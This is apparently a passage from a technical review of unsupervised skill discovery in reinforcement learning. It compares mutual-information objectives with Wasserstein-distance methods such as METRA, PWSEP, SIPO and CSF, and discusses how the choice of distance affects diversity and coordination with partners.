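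Part of Ji and colleagues' result seems to extend to such cases. Their bound holds for any set of skills in any finite world, and a partner with a fixed policy makes the game equivalent to one such world. With random rewards of the same kind, $J$ with a new partner should therefore be at least about half the information that the codes carry about future states with that partner. The bound doesn't depend on the information measured in training, which would be a useful guide only if each code had almost the same results with the new partner.

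The assumption of independent rewards is also harder to justify for partners, because it treats every state as equally likely to be valuable, whereas a partner with a different convention may change the value of only a few states. The bound also assumes that the agent knows the rewards before it chooses a policy, but an agent paired with a stranger has to discover which policy works.

Meta Representations for Agents has a further gap, because its term $I(g;a\mid o)$ measures information about actions, not future states. If two buttons open the same door and each of two codes makes the agent press a different one, the code shares 1 bit with the action but may share no information with future states. Eysenbach and colleagues note that a state can include the previous action. The bound would then apply, but only for rewards that also depend on which button the agent pressed.

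### Adding a distance

Ozair and colleagues proposed replacing the KL divergence inside mutual information with the Wasserstein distance $W$:

$$I_W(X;Y)=W\big(p(x,y),\;p(x)\,p(y)\big)$$

This Wasserstein dependency measure is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one of these distributions into the other. If probability can move only between positions, the measure is 0.01 metres for the robot that stops a centimetre to either side and 10 metres for the one that stops ten metres to either side.

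The Wasserstein distance between two skills' state distributions is the largest difference in average reward that the skills could have under any reward that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. An objective based on this distance would therefore give the million skills within a millimetre of one point almost no credit for being different. This addresses the problem with smooth rewards, but not with rewards that the agent doesn't control, because skills can be kilometres apart and still earn the same if the reward depends on something else.

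Park and colleagues made the idea practical for skill discovery. METRA learns a map $\phi$ of the states in which one time step can cover a distance of at most 1. The skill $z$ is a direction on this map, and the agent's reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^{\top}z$$

Over an episode, these rewards add up to how far the agent has moved in the direction $z$. METRA measures the distance between states by the minimum number of steps from one to the other, so it also works with camera images, where distances between pixel values may mean little. Park and colleagues report that METRA was the first method to discover varied ways of moving a simulated quadruped and humanoid from images without a task reward.

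Yang and colleagues use Wasserstein distance to find the corners that information misses. Their PWSEP algorithm adds one skill at a time, choosing the one farthest from every mixture of the skills it already has. In the three-room example, if every pair of rooms is 1 apart, "wander" is 0.1 from the nearest mixture of "go left" and "go right", so PWSEP would add it next. Yang and colleagues prove that PWSEP eventually finds every corner, which in theory solves the problem that Eysenbach and colleagues left open. But it needs one round per corner, and a world with ten states and five actions can have millions of corners. They also show that for a limited number of skills, spreading them farther apart doesn't always bring them closer to the corners they miss.

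### Distance between team strategies

*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) applied state distance to cooperative teams. It describes a football player that stands idle near its own goal and takes random actions. Measures that compare actions can give a high diversity score even though the team's strategy never changes.

They also compared three routes across a five-by-five grid. Routes 1 and 2 both stay close to the diagonal, while route 3 follows the edge:

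| Measure of difference | Routes 1 and 2 | Routes 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories (mutual information) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One action at a time | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Distance between states visited | 5.7 | 11.3 |

Mutual information is the same for the two pairs, and the single-action measure ranks them in the wrong order. Only the state distance matches what a person would see.

The SIPO method trains one team policy at a time for return and requires each new policy to be at least a set state distance from the earlier ones. It was tested on three football tasks, with four policies trained per run. The measure of diversity was the number of different passing routes the policies used. The Wasserstein version of SIPO found an average of 3.0 routes in every task. When a measure based on actions replaced state distance, the averages were 2.7, 2.3 and 1.7. Ordinary training from different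 random seeds found 2.7, 1.7 and 2.0, so most of the variety in the first and easiest task appeared without a diversity objective.

The football averages come from only three seeds. In one of two StarCraft battles, the Wasserstein version of SIPO scored 0.056 on a measure of how varied the visited states were, below the 0.070 of an earlier method based on actions, though another version of SIPO scored 0.072. Fu and colleagues measured variety within the policy sets but did not measure how well the policies played with unfamiliar players.

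### Does the distance explain the gains?

In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that mutual information can largely explain METRA's success. They show that METRA's way of learning its map approximately maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between codes and transitions. Replacing it with that bound didn't reduce performance in tests on a simulated four-legged robot. Their method, contrastive successor features (CSF), uses the bound to learn the map and performed about as well as METRA across six tasks.

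CSF rewards the agent using only one of the two parts of its mutual-information bound. That part increases when the agent's movement matches its own code. The other part, which METRA also leaves out of the agent's reward, subtracts matches with other codes. When Zheng and colleagues put it back, CSF failed to discover skills. With both parts, moving farther on the learned map adds less and less reward once the code is easy to identify, whereas with only the first, the reward keeps growing in proportion to the distance. The experiments therefore suggest that the Wasserstein formulation is unnecessary, but a reward for distance on the learned map may still be essential.

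Recent work still uses this approach. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) keeps METRA's objective for learning its map, and *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* uses the same form of reward with representations that account for symmetry. *COLLIE* (2026) describes methods that add prior knowledge to avoid unnecessary exploration. One of them, DoDont, uses a classifier's output as the distance, so the designer can influence which differences count.

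Rho and colleagues put less weight on distance. They examine five skill-discovery methods that use mutual information and ask what besides mutual information makes the behaviour useful. The answer is recorded motion for the robot to imitate in one method, a task reward for leaping and climbing in another, and the competitive game in their own.

### The cost of choosing a distance

A distance can only help if it reflects differences that matter. Ozair and colleagues acknowledge that their measure needs a distance from the start, and they compare this distance to a prior belief about the task. Yang and colleagues say that choosing the cost of moving between states may take strong prior knowledge. Fu and colleagues assume that their algorithm has direct access to features such as object positions, and warn that without this access, performance may depend on the quality of learned features.

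Using the number of time steps between states as the distance requires less knowledge of the task, but it can still be the wrong distance for coordination. Two people who meet in a corridor have to pass on compatible sides. Stepping left and stepping right end only a step or two apart, while the far end of the building may be a hundred steps away. Park and colleagues note that the choice of distance determines which behaviours an agent with a limited set of skills learns first. Under this distance, an agent would get far more credit for walking to the other end of the building than for learning to pass on both sides. Measuring the distance between partners by how badly they score together would distinguish the two sides of the corridor, but it can also reward deliberate sabotage.
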